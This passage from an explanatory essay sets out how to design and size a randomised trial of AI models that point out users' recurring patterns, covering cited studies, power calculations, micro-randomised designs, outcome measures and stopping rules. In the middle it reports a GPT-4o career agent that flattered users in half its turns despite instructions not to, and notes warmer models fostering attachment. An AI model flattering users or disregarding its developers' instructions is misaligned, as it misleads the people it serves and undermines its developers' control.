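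Comparing users with people on a waiting list is still much better than having no comparison group. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) reports that people who used Ash, an AI built for mental health, had better sleep and higher life satisfaction after four weeks, but acknowledges that natural recovery or regression to the mean could explain the improvement. Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually bad measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. If the assistant points out Maya's pattern in her worst week of the year, her next month will probably look better even if the comment had no effect.

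### Journals and coaches that use people's own records

Some journaling tools come closer to showing people their own behaviour. *Not All Nudges Land* (Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal, 2026) analysed 369 journal entries by 20 students who used MindScape, a journal that bases its prompts on behaviour recorded by a phone. It compared each student's behaviour in the three days before an entry with the three days after. Walking improved in 58% of cases, but behaviour that depended on other people, such as conversations over food, improved in only 15% to 22%.

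This suggests that a remark would do less for Maya, whose problem involves her manager, than for Daniel, who can close his laptop by himself. But the measure is crude because it counted any increase in walking as an improvement. A student whose walking varied at random would "improve" about half the time, and the overall rate was 46%. Rare events score even lower, because none before and none after counts as no improvement, which may partly explain the low rates for social behaviour. The analysis also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the journal caused any of the changes.

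*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by answering nearly identical questions on a static form. In the larger of the trial's two studies, the people who talked to the agent were slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful afterwards. They were also more flexible about their careers, so the result isn't clearly bad, though the programme was meant to help them commit.

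The researchers coded 17,930 turns of conversation to look for a reason. The form had one prompt for each decision, while the agent asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. Doubtful people may have hesitated more and so been pressed more, but the finding fits the advice to raise Maya's pattern once and then drop it.

The agent also did not follow some of its instructions. Its developers had told it not to flatter people, but it praised them in half of its turns. They had also told it to challenge people gently, and it almost never did. The same problem could affect a trial of assistants that are meant to point out users' repeated behaviour. If the assistant rarely did so, researchers might wrongly conclude that pointing it out has no effect. They would therefore have to check the transcripts as well as the outcomes.

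### Designing the missing trial

A good trial would change only what the assistant says. Everyone would have memory switched on and would agree beforehand that the assistant might comment on problems they keep returning to. They would each write down a goal in their own words, such as "hand over one of my three projects". The same software would then look for recurring requests in everyone's chats, using the same counting rule. Whenever it found a pattern and a check confirmed the count, it would assign that person at random to one of three versions:

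1. **Memory without comment.** The assistant uses what it remembers to write Maya a better draft and doesn't mention the pattern.
2. **Frequencies only.** After the draft, it asks whether she wants to talk about her messages to her manager. If she says yes, it tells her that it can find ten such chats since 2 March.
3. **Frequencies with interpretation.** It makes the same offer and gives the same count, then adds, "You may be putting off a conversation with her, or you may have sent every message and got nowhere."

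Comparing the second version with the first would show whether offering people a count helps, and comparing the third with the second would show whether interpretation adds anything. Assigning people only after the software has found a pattern avoids filling the trial with people it has nothing to tell. The offer to talk might help by itself, so a well-funded trial could add a fourth group that is asked "How are things with your manager?" but given no count.

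The main analysis should count everyone in the group the software assigned them to, including people who decline the offer to hear about a pattern. People who accept may already be more ready to change, so comparing only them with everyone in the group where the assistant stayed silent could overstate the effect of pointing out the pattern.

### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison between two groups of equal size, the number of people in each group is roughly

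*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly find a difference in 5% of trials if none existed. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of size *d*.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | People per group | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 175 | about 525 |
| 0.2 | about 393 | about 1,180 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | about 4,710 |

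The formula divides by the square of *d*, so detecting an effect one-third as large takes nine times as many people. Whole programmes of self-monitoring produced effects of only about 0.2 to 0.4, and one remark beneath a draft will probably have a smaller effect, so 0.1 is the safer assumption.

Refusals reduce the average effect further. If the remark has an effect of 0.3 on people who hear it, but half of those offered it decline, the average effect is 0.15, and each group needs about 700 people. The table also assumes that nobody drops out and that researchers test only one comparison. Google DeepMind planned for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.3, because it wanted at least 90% power and allowed for testing several outcomes. Nearly 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the end of the fifth.

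Finding 4,710 people with a suitable pattern could be difficult. If one user in ten shows such a pattern during the trial, the software would have to monitor about 47,000 people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could do this easily, but it would have a commercial interest in the result. Outside researchers should therefore control the analysis and publish the plan for it before the trial starts.

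### Randomising each opportunity to speak

An ordinary trial assigns each person to a group once. In a micro-randomised trial, the software chooses at random whether to send a message each time it could send one. The same person gets a message on some occasions and not on others, and researchers compare what happens soon afterwards.

Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, illustrate this with Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. At eight every evening for 30 days, the app randomly chose between no message, a standard message and a newly written one for each of 349 people, making 10,470 choices in all. The main outcome was whether someone opened the app within an hour. For each kind of message, the researchers estimated

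effect = log [*P*(opens the app | message) / *P*(opens the app | no message)]

where *P* is a probability. The calculation averages over whatever messages people had received earlier. Without a message, people opened the app 3.6% of the time. Standard messages made this 3.62 times as likely and new ones 3.27 times.

This design suits pattern confrontation because the value of a remark depends heavily on when it is made. Researchers could learn whether people respond better in the morning, after finishing a task or when they have a decision to make. They can also exclude from the randomisation any moments when the software shouldn't comment, such as when Maya is upset or in a hurry.

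Daniel could agree to have the assistant ask, on a random half of the nights when he opens a work chat after ten, whether his work can wait. Every night he opens such a chat, researchers would check whether he was still working half an hour later. Twenty nights would give twenty observations, although these would provide less evidence than observations of twenty different people. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) has already used this design to test an AI tool.

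Maya's case is harder because once she knows about the ten chats, researchers can't use the assistant's later silence to learn what would have happened if it had never told her. Micro-randomisation measures the effect of one more message, given what came before, rather than the effect of having such messages for months compared with having none. An assistant that raises each pattern only once also gives researchers few occasions to randomise. The trial should therefore assign people like Maya to one of the three versions for several months, and use micro-randomisation for smaller choices, such as whether the offer appears today or in the next suitable chat.

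A small trial can still be too small even if it randomises people repeatedly. Lin and Qian calculate that a trial like Drink Less would need 1,197 people to reliably detect the difference between its two kinds of message. Opening an app also doesn't show that someone is drinking less, and researchers could easily make the same mistake with Maya by treating a click on the offer as a change in her behaviour.

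### Choosing the outcomes

The main outcome should be progress on the goal the person wrote down at the start. Researchers should choose the main outcome in advance, because testing six independent outcomes at the 5% level gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the person's own goal | Ask what has happened, and have someone who doesn't know the person's group rate it | Giving up a goal can be a sensible decision |
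| Accuracy of self-knowledge | Compare people's estimates of their behaviour with a diary or dated records | They may only be repeating the assistant's count |
| Reliance | Test whether they accept bad suggestions, and ask whether they miss the assistant between chats | Frequent use may just mean that it is useful |
| Disclosure | Count personal details in their messages, and ask how much they shared | A fall could mean that they feel watched or that the problem is over |
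| Regret | Ask about what they shared and decided, at the end and again months later | People may not regret anything until a leak or a bad decision |
| Contact with other people | Ask how often they see or talk to friends and family, and whom they would ask for help | Circumstances such as moving house also affect it |

Self-knowledge needs the most care to measure, because if the assistant has told Maya that she asked for ten drafts, she can answer "ten" without understanding herself any better. It would be fairer to ask her about things the assistant can't count, such as how often she raised a problem with her manager in the past two weeks, and compare her answer with a short daily diary. Keeping a diary is a form of self-monitoring, so all three groups should keep one.

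Studies of these assistants could use several existing measures. *Tailored to you* tested reliance by having people choose alternative uses for a household item and counting how many impossible suggestions they accepted from the AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people before and after 28 days of chatbot conversations whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and separately whether they would choose a human. Both questions are needed because a user could start confiding in an assistant and still confide in friends.

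A model could estimate these outcomes from chat transcripts, so people wouldn't have to fill in questionnaires. But Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that such scores are only weak approximations unless somebody has validated them properly. They also note that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their chats. This would affect all three groups, but it might also mean that the silent version still draws Maya's attention to her habits, because she would know that somebody was looking at them.

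### Why satisfaction and return visits mislead

Companies already measure how much people like a reply and how often they come back, but Kirk and colleagues show why neither is a good substitute for the outcomes above. At first, people found the warmer models much more engaging than the colder ones, but over 20 sessions this advantage fell from 11 points to 4. People also grew sadder about their conversations ending, especially with the warmer models. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warmer models lifted people's mood after a chat but had no detectable benefit for their wellbeing after a month.

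Users may therefore rate a single chat highly because of a pleasure that doesn't last, and they may return more out of attachment than because they benefit. In the trial proposed here, the version that stays silent about repeated behaviour could easily score higher on both measures without helping anyone reach a goal.

Usage figures also can't show why someone leaves. If Maya hears the count and never asks for another draft, she may have talked to her manager or taken her problems elsewhere. *Breaking Negative Cycles* (2026) studies how people engage with a voice journal, using the number of entries, the length of sessions and a usability questionnaire. These measures can show whether people are able and willing to use a tool, but not whether it helped them break a cycle. Satisfaction is still worth recording, because people who hate the remarks will probably switch memory off.

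### When to stop

People should be able to leave the trial at any time, and the rules for refusals and for emergencies like Tom's should apply in every group, including the silent one. In every conversation, Kirk and colleagues gave people a button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. A similar button would be useful here.

An independent committee should compare the groups on dates fixed in advance. The comparison matters because some people will get worse whatever the assistant does. Luettgau and colleagues found that about 6% to 8% of participants in every condition, including the hobby group, had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety after two to three weeks. If a few people in one group become distressed, they should get help, but the assistant's remarks may not have caused their distress.

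The committee could pause a version if the rate of deterioration among its users were three percentage points higher than in the silent group, for example 10% instead of 7%. With 1,570 people per group, that would be 157 people compared with 110, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. With 175 per group, it would be about 18 compared with 12, which could easily be chance. A trial just large enough to detect a moderate benefit could therefore miss a serious harm, so researchers have good reason to recruit more people even if they expect a large effect.

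The trial should also pause if checks show that more than one in twenty of the assistant's counts is wrong, or if the assistant mentions a private pattern in front of someone else. Stopping early because a version seems to work should require much stronger evidence, since early gains can fade within weeks. The committee could drop the interpretations sooner if the halfway results suggest they are unlikely to do better than a plain count, because interpretations are the remarks most likely to be wrong about someone.
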